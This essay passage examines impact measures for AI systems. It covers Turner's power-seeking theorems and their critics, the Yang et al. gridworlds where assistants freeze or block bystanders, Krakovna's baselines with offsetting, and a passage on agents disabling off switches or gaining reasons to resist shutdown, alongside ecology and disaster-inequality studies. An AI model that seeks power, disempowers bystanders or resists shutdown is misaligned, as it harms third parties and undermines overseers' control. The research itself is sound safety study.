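### From optimal policies to trained systems

The AI agent in the maze gained from trapping the human, and some people worry that real AI systems would learn to do similar things. They often cite two theorems that Turner and his co-authors proved in 2021. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of all those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most goals. And if an agent has to choose between two separate regions, going to the one with more possible futures tends to be optimal.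 To define "most", we take any goal, or any distribution of goals, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each side.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can die to a ghost now, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in four, so twice as many of these goals favour staying alive as favour dying.

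A real system may behave very differently after training from a policy that is optimal in theory. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable from death to fruit if, whenever its settings lead it to choose death, rearranging some of them would lead it to choose fruit. Suppose every combination of settings that leads to death can be rearranged in n ways that lead to fruit, with no combination produced twice. Then at least n times as many combinations lead to fruit as to death.

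Maximising value satisfies the condition, as does a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, but a rule that always chooses death does not. The paper applies the same reasoning to training, where the settings are the reward function that designers supply. The two researchers speculate that useful training methods will be highly retargetable, since people want to be able to use an AI system for many different tasks.

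This is an improvement because it no longer assumes that training produces a perfect maximiser. But it still relies on counting possible settings, and designers don't choose settings by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the original theorems. If an agent's goal ranks being shut down above everything else, it will let people shut it down, and we can learn little about what it will do from the fact that most shuffled versions of its goal would make it resist.

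He also describes a way to reverse the argument from counting states. Suppose we replace the single state of being shut down with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal, so we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. This seems unlikely to work, presumably because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and would value them about equally. If so, the number of states on each side was never a good guide to what the agent would want.

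This problem also affected the count for the drowned deer, which rose from 65% to 94% when its dry surroundings contained more places. Thorstad adds that wanting to keep one's options open is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has some truth but may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

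Turner has come to share some of these doubts. A researcher writing as ricraz told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world would require infinite computing power. Turner disagreed at length, comparing his work to modelling a cow as a sphere before adding the details. He later added a note calling his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in its own planning, rather than the reward function its designers wrote.

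The reward used in training doesn't necessarily become the system's goal, as the 2022 paper acknowledges in a footnote. So even a correct theorem about most reward functions doesn't establish what goals a trained system will have.

We can still use power to measure what happens to the deer and the fish, because this only requires knowing what each could achieve under many goals, whether or not an AI system would seek power for itself. The doubts about power-seeking do matter for predicting who will cause the next flood. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), Turner wrote that he saw no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He still worried about people building AI systems into agents and giving them such tasks, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states,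 and wealth and power collecting in opaque systems and their owners' hands.

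## Capabilities: what each agent can do once the event has happened

How well an animal fares after a flood depends partly on what it can do in water, whatever caused the flood. Capabilities also matter when the event is good, as in Turner's example of the ore. If two settlers find the same hills and both want to get rich, R and s₀ in the formula for attainable utility are the same for both, and only the policies available to them differ.

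The find may still be worth something to a settler who can't reach the ore yet, if better tools will arrive later. Suppose the ore is worth 100 to anyone who can start mining at once, the tools will arrive in ten years, and the discount factor is 0.9 per year. The find is then worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, to the settler who has to wait, but it would be worth nothing if the tools never arrived.

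The economist Amartya Sen applied similar reasoning to fairness in *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), a lecture at Stanford University about what a society that values equality should try to make equal. People differ in the use they can make of the same goods, so giving everyone equal goods doesn't settle the question. For example, Sen argues that a disabled person may need things to get about that an able-bodied person doesn't. He has also pointed out that someone can earn more and eat more than a neighbour and still find it harder to stay well nourished, because of parasites or pregnancy.

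In the capability approach, a capability is something a person can do or be if they choose, such as travelling or being well nourished, and a functioning is a capability the person has realised. Conversion factors are the conditions that determine whether someone can turn goods into a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* divides them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions.

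Conversion factors therefore cover more than the "capabilities" on Turner's list. A person's climate is an environmental conversion factor, but Turner would probably count it as part of the person's vantage point. Both approaches count an ability even if nobody uses it. But attainable utility is specific to one goal, so a person's whole set of capabilities is closer to what Turner calls power.

### Large mammals after Cyclone Idai

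A flood let researchers test whether animals with the same goal fare differently because of what their bodies can do. Cyclone Idai reached the coast of Mozambique on 15 March 2019 and passed over Gorongosa National Park, about 100 km inland. More than 200 mm of rain fell there in 24 hours, nearly a quarter of the park's yearly average, and the water around Lake Urema rose to more than 5 metres deep. Several research projects already had GPS collars, camera traps and water sensors in place. In *Trait-based sensitivity of large mammals to a catastrophic tropical cyclone*, Walker, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) combined the data from these projects to find out which animals suffered most.

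The closest parallel in the park to the two deer in the valley was a group of eight collared bushbuck, a small antelope. Three died within a week. Those three had weighed 35.7 kg on average, and the survivors 46.0 kg. All three had started moving towards higher ground, so they seem to have had much the same plan as the survivors, but they died where the water was more than 1.5 metres deep. One survivor escaped by crossing quickly from one termite mound to the next. The mounds, which can be 5 metres high and 20 metres wide, had become islands in the flood. None of the 32 collared nyala, kudu, sable and elephants died, and all four species are larger than bushbuck.

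Aerial counts in October 2018 and November 2020 showed how whole populations had changed:

| Species | Typical weight | Main habitat | Change in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oribi and reedbuck | 17–76 kg | Mostly floodplain | Down 47–53% |
| Waterbuck | 215 kg | Mostly floodplain | Down 12% |
| Wildebeest, buffalo and elephant | 214–4,000 kg | Less tied to the floodplain | Up about 27% each |

Waterbuck weigh about as much as wildebeest, but their numbers fell while wildebeest numbers rose. Observers estimated that at least 3,300 waterbuck died, with 7.44 carcasses per square kilometre in the floodplain and only 0.24 in the woodland. Habitat mattered as well as body size, and the two were not significantly correlated across the 13 herbivore species. Body size alone accounted for 28% of the variation in population change between species, after a correction for the small number of species.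 Habitat alone accounted for 22%, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither predicted population changes between 2014 and 2018, when there was no cyclone.

Walker and colleagues explain these observations by two disadvantages of being small. Small animals can't travel as far to escape the water or find food, and they burn more energy for their weight, so they are worse at enduring a shortage. The evidence for the second is better. Plants in the flooded area grew less than usual for three months, and DNA in the animals' dung showed that herbivores had switched to taller, woodier and less nutritious plants. Later that year, bushbuck and nyala were in worse condition than in earlier years, but the larger kudu were not. In Sen's terms, body size acted as a conversion factor, since a poor supply of leaves could keep a kudu in normal condition but not a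 bushbuck.

The evidence that small animals couldn't get away fast enough comes mainly from the eight bushbuck, a very small sample. Researchers also couldn't assign body size at random, so some other difference between large and small species may have contributed.

The table's last row also doesn't show a benefit of the cyclone. Herbivore numbers in Gorongosa had been rising almost continuously since 1994 as the animals recovered from Mozambique's civil war, so elephants would probably have become more numerous without the storm, perhaps by more than 27%. To calculate the cyclone's impact on them, we would need to know how they would have fared without it, and a count from before the storm doesn't show that.

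African wild dogs may have been more like the fish. The flood drove waterbuck out of the floodplain into woods where the dogs hunted, and waterbuck then made up a larger share of the dogs' kills. Walker and colleagues found no deaths among the 22 wild dogs and lions whose fates they knew, and both populations grew between the two counts. But the park had only one pack of wild dogs, which conservationists had brought in in 2018, and a new pack might have grown anyway.

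Body size may be only a rough guide to what an animal can do in a flood. *Effects of an Extreme Weather Event on Primate Populations*, another study of Gorongosa, found that baboons in the worst-flooded areas moved to dry ground and had returned to their usual pattern within eight weeks. Aerial counts showed no dramatic fall in the number of troops over the following year. Baboons are smaller than many of the antelopes that suffered, but they can climb trees and eat a wide range of foods, which may be why they coped so well.

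### Disaster damage and household wealth

Some of the abilities that matter most to people after a disaster are financial. A homeowner with insurance can claim for a ruined roof, while a tenant in the same street may just have to pay more rent. In *Damages Done*, Howell and Elliott (2018) looked for such differences in a survey that interviewed the same American families every two years from 1999 to 2013. They analysed men and women separately, found similar patterns, and published the results for 3,408 women.

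The two sociologists matched each woman's household wealth to the property damage that natural hazards had caused in her county. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much wealth people would have gained or lost over the period if local damage had been very low, and how much if it had been very high. The model controlled for starting wealth, age, education, home ownership and several other characteristics.

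| Race | Change in wealth with $100,000 of damage in the county | Change with $10 billion of damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +$26,000 | +$126,000 | +$100,000 |
| Black | +$19,000 | −$27,000 | −$46,000 |
| Latino | +$72,000 | −$29,000 | −$101,000 |
| Other (mostly Asian) | +$21,000 | −$10,000 | −$31,000 |

Without the breakdown by race, the model shows average wealth rising with local damage. That average alone could suggest that hurricanes and floods benefit American households. The figures for Latino women are less certain than those for white and Black women because the sample included only about 200 Latino women (6%).

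Home ownership also mattered, as owners' wealth rose with local damage while renters' wealth fell. The published paper gives this gap as −7.86 in the text and −11.40 in the results table, but the direction is the same. The gap remained when the model also allowed the effect of damage to vary by race and education, so it doesn't merely reflect white Americans' higher rate of home ownership.

Federal aid widened the differences. Howell and Elliott compared counties that received $900 million from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) with counties that received $1,000, holding the amount of damage constant. White residents of the counties with more aid accumulated $55,000 more wealth than similar white residents elsewhere, and Black residents accumulated $82,000 less than similar Black residents elsewhere.

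Howell and Elliott's explanation is that insurance and public aid are mainly meant to restore property. Property owners can receive payouts and cheap loans, and some find new business opportunities in the rebuilding. People who don't own property are more likely to lose their jobs, have to move, or pay higher rent because fewer homes are left. Their lesson for policy is that "equal aid is not equitable aid", which is close to what Sen said about equal goods.

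This is plausible, but the study didn't observe it. The survey recorded what people paid for insurance but not what insurers paid them, and adding premiums to the model barely changed the differences by race, education and home ownership. The aid figures were county totals, so they don't show who got the money. Howell said it was "unclear why" more FEMA aid was making inequality worse, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds White Wealth Rises after Disasters*.

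The study also measures damage by county, so two women in the same county may have faced different flooding, since one could have lived beside the river and the other on a hill. Some of the difference in their wealth may come from where they lived, even though the model accounts for neighbourhood income, education and employment. The study is good evidence that the same local disaster goes with gains for some groups and losses for others, but weaker evidence about how much of this comes from what people could do afterwards.

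### Measuring abilities without knowing the goal

The ecologists could assume that a bushbuck wants to live, and the sociologists could assume that most people prefer more money to less. An AI system working among strangers often won't know what they want. One solution is to measure a person's empowerment, which, unlike power, depends only on how strongly their actions determine their future states.

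The formula uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

E(s) = I(A ; S_H | S₀ = s)

Here s is the present state, A is the sequence of actions the agent takes over the next H steps, and S_H is the state at the end of them. I is the mutual information between the two. For a single action a and a resulting state s′, it works out as:

I = Σₐ p(a) Σₛ′ p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

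The fraction compares how likely a result is after a particular action with how likely it is overall. If the choice of action makes no difference, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the agent has no empowerment.

In the original 2005 definition, empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) do not take this maximum, and they call the result effective empowerment. They shorten this to "empowerment", and the rest of this section uses the word in the same sense.

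Suppose someone is standing in a corridor with a door on either side, and is equally likely to choose either one. If each door always opens into its own room, her choice determines where she ends up, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If she ends up in the wrong room a quarter of the time, her empowerment falls to about 0.19 bits. If a machine selects the room by coin toss, regardless of her choice, her empowerment is 0.

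In all three cases she can end up in either room, so a measure that only counts reachable rooms gives two each time. This is the main difference between reachability and empowerment. Yang and colleagues argue that an assistant could steadily weaken a person's influence over events without making any state unreachable, and that reachability measures would not detect this.

Empowerment is also limited, because it doesn't measure how good or bad the results are. A choice between two pleasant rooms counts as much as a choice between a pleasant room and a burning one. In the invented flood, the deer that can swim can reach two places both before and after the water rises, so its empowerment over one move stays at 1 bit. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0 for the deer that can't swim and rises from 0 to 1 for the fish.

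### An assistant, its user and a bystander

Yang and colleagues use empowerment to study how an AI system that helps one person affects others who share the same space. In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it increasingly hard for the rest of the team to organise their own work. The assistant has no goal of hindering them and may lack information about what they need.

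The model has three agents. The user is the person the assistant is supposed to help. The bystander has goals too and can act, but the assistant's training takes no account of the bystander's interests. Only the assistant learns.

To measure what the assistant does to the bystander, they add up the bystander's empowerment at every step of an episode, with later steps counting for less. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant, which is placed in the same environment with the same two people. Then they subtract:

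disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

If the result is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The definition doesn't require any bad intention.

They also prove a theorem about when this happens. A trade-off action gives the user better prospects for empowerment than the reference assistant would, and the bystander worse ones. Suppose the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does. The bystander loses overall if the number of extra choices, multiplied by the minimum loss each one causes the bystander, is larger than the bystander's total gain from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, ten extra trade-off actions that each reduce the bystander's prospects by at least 0.2 add up to a loss of at least 2, so the bystander ends up worse off unless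 the gains elsewhere come to 2 or more.

This is little more than bookkeeping, and we can't use it to estimate how often a real assistant would choose trade-off actions. But it does show that the problem lies in the assistant's choices. A building may have many doors that the assistant could block, but the bystander loses nothing if the assistant leaves them alone.

### What happened in 400 layouts

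To see how often assistants choose such actions, the researchers built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid. Each grid has 25 squares, some with walls and some with boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander each have a goal square and take the shortest route to it. When one of them arrives, they earn a point and their goal reappears somewhere else. The assistant can help the user by moving boxes.

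A program generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of the assistant's ability. At the first level, the assistant occupies a square and can only push boxes next to it. At the second, it can also pull them. At the third, it has no body and can move any box on the board. At the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for three steps at any time.

The researchers trained assistants with two different objectives. Under empowerment maximisation, the assistant earns reward for raising the user's empowerment and doesn't need to know what the user wants. Under goal inference, it works out the user's goal and earns reward for helping the user get there. The reference assistant moved at random. The percentages below are the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. (The caption of the original table has "user" here, but the text makes it clear that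 this means the bystander.)

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. The 96% is striking, but the other figures need more careful interpretation. They count any loss of empowerment as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or hinder the bystander would score around 50%. Most of the figures in the table are near or below that. In 73 of the 100 layouts behind the lowest figure, the bystander had at least as much empowerment with the trained assistant as with one that moved at random.

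The objective made no statistically significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger assistants on the same layouts, so the layout alone can't explain the result. Greater ability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. With empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box instead of only those beside it. The researchers suspect that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in someone else's way by accident.

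### Why freezing had opposite effects

Giving the assistant the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate from 58% to 96% under goal inference. Under empowerment maximisation, the rate went from 31% to 27%, a change small enough to be chance. We need to explain why the goal-inference assistant used its new power against the bystander so much more than the other assistant did.

Yang and colleagues think the reason is how each objective treats the bystander's movements. The assistant that pursues the user's goal treats a bystander's movements near the user as noise that may interfere with the plan, and freezing the bystander removes it. In the layout they examined, this assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user.

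The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating many possible futures in which the bystander moves at random. Its estimate already allows for this movement, so the assistant has less to gain by stopping the bystander. This is a hypothesis, and it gives no reason to think that empowerment maximisation protects bystanders in general. The protection comes from a detail of how the assistant estimates the user's prospects, and the assistant hasn't learned to care about the bystander.

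The bystander also lost out in less direct ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened under empowerment maximisation but not under goal inference. In another, the assistant used boxes to make a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box that would have let it out, because the user's goal never appeared there.

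### Including the bystander in the objective

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tested an equally weighted sum of the two in a separate set of 110 layouts, where an agent has to pick up a key before it can score at its goal. In these layouts, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 cases, or 96%, so the low rates for this objective in the earlier layouts don't hold in every kind of environment.

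In 52% of those 106 layouts, the assistant with the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment compared with the assistant that served only the user. In the other 48%, it made no significant difference. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. In one layout described in detail, both people still did better with the joint objective than with an assistant that moved at random.

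Equal weights are only one option, and the researchers say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. They also note that the method becomes harder to use as the number of bystanders grows, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do. A scheduling assistant might know this about the manager's team, but a delivery robot on a crowded pavement would not know it about the people it passes.

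### How far the results carry

The boards are tiny, and the experiments measure empowerment over only three steps. The program that generated the 400 layouts also put the user where boxes could trap it, so that the assistant had something useful to do. Real offices and streets are much larger, and people in them can usually find another way round.

The user and the bystander never learn from experience. They replan their routes when boxes move, but a bystander whom the assistant has frozen ten times will still walk towards the user. A real person might keep away, complain, or switch the machine off. These responses could reduce the harm, or they could mean that people give up places and activities they used to enjoy. We can't determine which from the model, and Yang and colleagues leave adaptive bystanders for future work.

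The experiments also measure something narrower than the definition. To estimate the bystander's empowerment at a given moment, the program tries each of the bystander's possible first moves many times. After that move, all three agents, including the assistant, move at random, and the program records where the bystander ends up. The trained assistant's behaviour therefore affects the result only through the situations it has already created. If an assistant waited beside a doorway and stepped into it whenever the bystander approached, the bystander would have very little influence over whether it got through, but the doorway would count as fairly open in the estimate until the assistant was standing in it. Empowerment was supposed to differ from reachability by accounting for this kind of interference.

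The results also depend on using a random assistant as the reference. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a bystander trapped in a corner. The trained assistant left the box where it was, which Yang and colleagues call disempowerment by omission. If the reference had been an assistant that did nothing, the measured loss would have been zero, because the bystander would have been equally stuck in both cases.

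## Vantage point: place, time and the point of comparison

Whether the bystander in the corner had lost anything depended on which other assistant one compared the trained one with. The impact of any event depends on a comparison like this and on where the agent is when the event happens. "Vantage point" covers both here, although Turner mostly uses the phrase for an agent's position and treats the need for a comparison separately.

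### Where the agent is

Objective impact can be local, as with the asteroid that left XYZ calm on Pebblia. A traffic jam is bad for nearly anyone stuck in it, but in Turner's drawing, another driver enjoys music in an open lane. Finding $100 is useful to nearly any agent standing in that spot, but it doesn't affect most of the universe.

But an event can also affect agents who are somewhere else. Turner describes objective impact "to a location" as impact on agents whose plans pass through it. A commuter still at home has already lost something if the blocked road is her only route to work. Fast journeys between random places on Earth usually go through an airport, so closing an airport affects people who live far from it and may have nothing else in common.

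The deer on the hill lost 3.6 in the invented flood for the same reason. If we put it further away, in hill country that gives it 0.6 per step, its loss is 4 × 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of steps to the valley. At ten steps the loss is about 1.4, and at thirty it is less than 0.2. The loss shrinks with distance because the valley made up a smaller part of the distant deer's future.

### What the agent expected

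In Turner's supernova example, people who grew up expecting the sun to explode gain a great deal if it doesn't. By the same reasoning, they lose nothing if it does, while people who never expected the explosion suffer a catastrophe.

Suppose a year of life is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9 per year, so an endless future is worth 10. People who have always known that the sun will explode in three years have an attainable utility of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. This falls to 1.9 after one year, 1 after two, and 0 on the day of the expected explosion. If the sun survives that day, their attainable utility jumps from 0 to 10. If it explodes, the attainable utility of someone who suspected nothing drops from 10 to 0.

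The attainable utility of people who expect the explosion falls every year, even without any news, because they have a year less to live. To get Turner's result, we therefore have to read "AU before the event" as what an agent expected to have on a given day, and compare that with what it has on that day. Someone who gave the explosion a 50% chance expected 5, so the impact on them is +5 or −5, depending on whether it happens.

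This describes surprise well but loss rather badly, since people who are resigned to a disaster still die in it. To measure their loss from the explosion, we need to compare how they fared with how they would have fared without it. By that comparison, everyone loses 10.

### Three baselines for AI systems

Researchers who want an AI system to limit its impact make a similar choice when they pick a baseline, the situation with which they compare the outcome. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three of them at DeepMind:

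- The starting state is the world as it was when the system began work.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing in place of its latest action. Everything it did earlier stays in the comparison.

The starting state works well as a point of comparison if only the system causes changes. To show what happens otherwise, the researchers built a gridworld with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way doesn't slow it down.

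An eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so when that state was the baseline, penalties for lost options led the agent to take the customer's sushi off the belt. Under the other two baselines, the agent left the dish alone because the customer would have eaten it anyway.

This is called interference, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later defined it exactly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They remove the reward for the task, leaving only the reward or penalty for side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can then score higher than it would by following its default behaviour, such as standing still. In their version of the restaurant, an agent that earned reward for keeping future tasks possible interfered once per episode. It never interfered when they stopped counting tasks that would have become impossible by default.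 With a neural network estimating the values, the same change reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05.

The inaction baseline fails differently. In another gridworld from 2018, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. The intact vase therefore departs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step.

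Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain after the rescue. If the agent keeps the vase safe, it ends with 50 − 15 = 35 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, it ends with 50 − 3 = 47 points. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and their agent did it under most of the penalties they tried with this baseline. The exceptions were mainly penalties that ignored any change the agent could reverse, since these did not penalize lifting the vase off the belt.

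Offsetting could be worse outside a gridworld. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that people may have made decisions based on a change the system caused long ago. If a system drained a marsh twenty years ago and families have since built houses there, this baseline would reward it for letting the water back in.

### Doing nothing at this step

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent receives no further penalty. In the tests, every penalty that used this baseline passed both the sushi and the vase environments.

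Its simplest form, however, misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing more. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which the designer simulates what happens if the agent acts now and then stops, and compares that with what happens if it doesn't act at all.

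Krakovna and colleagues compare the whole of both futures, with later steps counting for less:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V₀ is the value of the situation now, V₁ its value one step later, and so on. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, with γ at 0.9. If the agent drops the vase and it breaks two steps later, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent holds on to it, the value is 1. The penalty for dropping the vase is based on the difference of 0.81, whereas comparing only the present moment would give a difference of 0.

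But the agent receives this penalty once, when it acts, and can't undo it later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post that Krakovna wrote under her LessWrong name, gives the example of a car on a straight road. The agent accelerates, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. The road leads to a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so it adds no further penalty, and braking would probably add one because it departs from the default.

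The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because the pedestrian would be alive if the system had never set off, which gives the system a reason to brake. Braking is a form of offsetting, because it undoes the earlier acceleration. Krakovna argues that offsetting is bad when it undoes what the task was for, as with the vase, and good when it reverses the effects of a step that was only a means to the task.

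Doing nothing can also be dangerous. At almost any point on a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline would therefore not penalize an agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) say that the inaction baseline has the same problem if a system takes over a moving car. They add that rollouts treat the agent as if it could never act again, so an agent considering a jump has to assume that it won't be able to prepare for the landing.

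### The sluice gate

Now suppose the AI system at the edge of the forest controls a sluice gate. A storm tide comes in while the gate is open. The system could close the gate but does nothing, and the valley floods. For the deer that can swim, the dry valley was worth 10 and the flooded one is worth 5.4. The system's impact on this deer is either −4.6 or zero, depending on the baseline and on how the gate came to be open.

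| How the gate came to be open | Starting state | System never installed | System installed but idle throughout | System idle at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was always open, and nobody else would have closed it | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It was always open, but a keeper whom the system replaced would have closed it | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The system opened it earlier to let a boat through | −4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0 |

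The two middle columns are both versions of the inaction baseline, because researchers sometimes define inaction as never switching the system on and sometimes as leaving it on but idle. The difference matters here because the keeper would still be there to close the gate if the system had never arrived. In the last row, the stepwise baseline's 0 covers only the failure to close the gate. With rollouts, the system would already have been penalised for the flood when it opened the gate, provided it could foresee the tide, but it would have no reason to close the gate afterwards. For the fish in the river, every −4.6 in the table becomes +4.5.

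Krakovna and colleagues defend the zeros in the first row. Doing nothing can have bad outcomes, they write, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't side effects. adamShimi, a reader of the 2020 post, wasn't fully satisfied, because he felt that killing someone by doing nothing differs from merely not killing someone by doing nothing. He asked whether impact measures could take account of that difference. Vika answered that they don't. If nobody ever deploys the system and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the system's impact. The baseline represents what happens by default, and deciding what *should* happen usually requires information from people about the particular environment.

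This is a sensible way to divide responsibilities when designing a penalty. If closing the gate was the system's job, the task reward should cover it, and leaving it open is a failure at the task. But the defence is much less convincing for the second row, where installing the system removed the person who would have saved the deer. A baseline in which the system has already replaced the keeper and sits idle leaves out the effect of that removal.

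### Proposed remedies

Krakovna's own proposal, in both the 2020 paper and the post, is to return to the inaction baseline and change how the system earns its reward. Designers would reward it for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. As long as this reward is larger than the penalty, the system gains nothing by putting the vase back. It still gains by closing the sluice gate after the boat has passed, because it gets no reward for an open gate.

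Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the system ignore other damage that results from finishing the task. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And a system that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Krakovna and colleagues had already found some trouble with off switches under the inaction baseline. In a gridworld where the agent could disable an off switch, it did so when the penalty counted only losses of ability, but not when the penalty counted gains as well.

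If designers can't change the reward in this way, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the system earns a reward for its task. After the rescue, the system's effects would be compared with a world where the vase is already off the belt. This requires rewards to be rare and to mark real achievements. The method also seems to fail in the sluice gate case. If the reward comes when the boat passes, the new baseline begins with the gate open, and the system again has no reason to close it.

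Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the system picks a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. If the period is long enough to include the tide, the system has a reason to close the gate. A short period ends before the tide, and a very long one again gives the system an incentive to flood the families on the marsh.

Others would compare against a better default than doing nothing. For the car, this could be following the road, but Krakovna and her co-authors say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Experts could write a safe policy by hand, but Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and not always feasible. In the comments on the 2020 post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. If the default were closing the gate at high tide, the system's failure would count as an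 impact in all three rows of the table. But somebody would first have to decide that the gate should be closed, and a different default might be better for the fish.

Lindner and colleagues also sketch a causal approach. Given a diagram of what causes what, the system would leave alone everything that follows from achieving its goal, and could undo anything else. This correctly distinguishes the vase from the gate, but it needs such a diagram and a task with a definite goal. In 2021, they regarded offsetting as an unsolved problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still used the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it doesn't penalize one action repeatedly and that doing nothing incurs no penalty.

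### When chance decides what would have happened

All the cases so far assume that things would have gone one definite way without the system's action. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement by the system can eventually change the weather. Lindner and colleagues warn that comparing the result with one exact alternative history makes almost every action appear to have a huge impact. A heavy penalty on impact then stops the system from doing anything, while a light one may let it cause real damage.

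One approach is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment with chaotic events, estimates these probabilities by running many simulations of each case. This takes a lot of computing and makes most sense at the end of an episode.

However, Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which we seem to want one particular history as the point of comparison. A robot is in a room when a person walks in, and one time in ten the person knocks over a vase. The robot shouldn't interfere on those occasions, and it shouldn't break the vase itself on the other nine. Suppose it prevents every accident but breaks the vase itself one time in ten. The vase then breaks exactly as often as it would have without the robot, so comparing only the probability that the vase breaks shows no impact.

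To catch this, the robot's designers would have to know each time whether the person was going to knock the vase over. In a simulation, they can replay the same random events with the robot standing still. Krakovna and her co-authors say it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

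## Knowledge: what the affected agent knows, and what the AI knows about it

It is hard to build a robot that knows exactly what would have happened without it, and the people and animals around it don't know everything either. An agent's believed attainable utility can therefore differ from its actual attainable utility. The believed figure is what the agent would calculate for itself. The actual figure is what it would really get by following the plan that looks best to it.

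An event can change one figure without changing the other. The table uses the numbers from the invented flood for a deer that is in the valley and can't swim.

| Event | Believed attainable utility | Actual attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| A dam breaks out of earshot, and the water is one step away | Stays at 10 | Falls from 10 to 1 |
| A deer fenced into the valley mistakes thunder for the flood | Falls from 10 to 1 | Stays at 10 |
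| The dam has broken, and a warning reaches the deer in time | Falls from 10 to 6.4 | Rises from 1 to 6.4 |

The fence is there because, without it, a frightened deer would waste a step on the hill before coming back, which would lower its actual attainable utility too, from 10 to 9.64.

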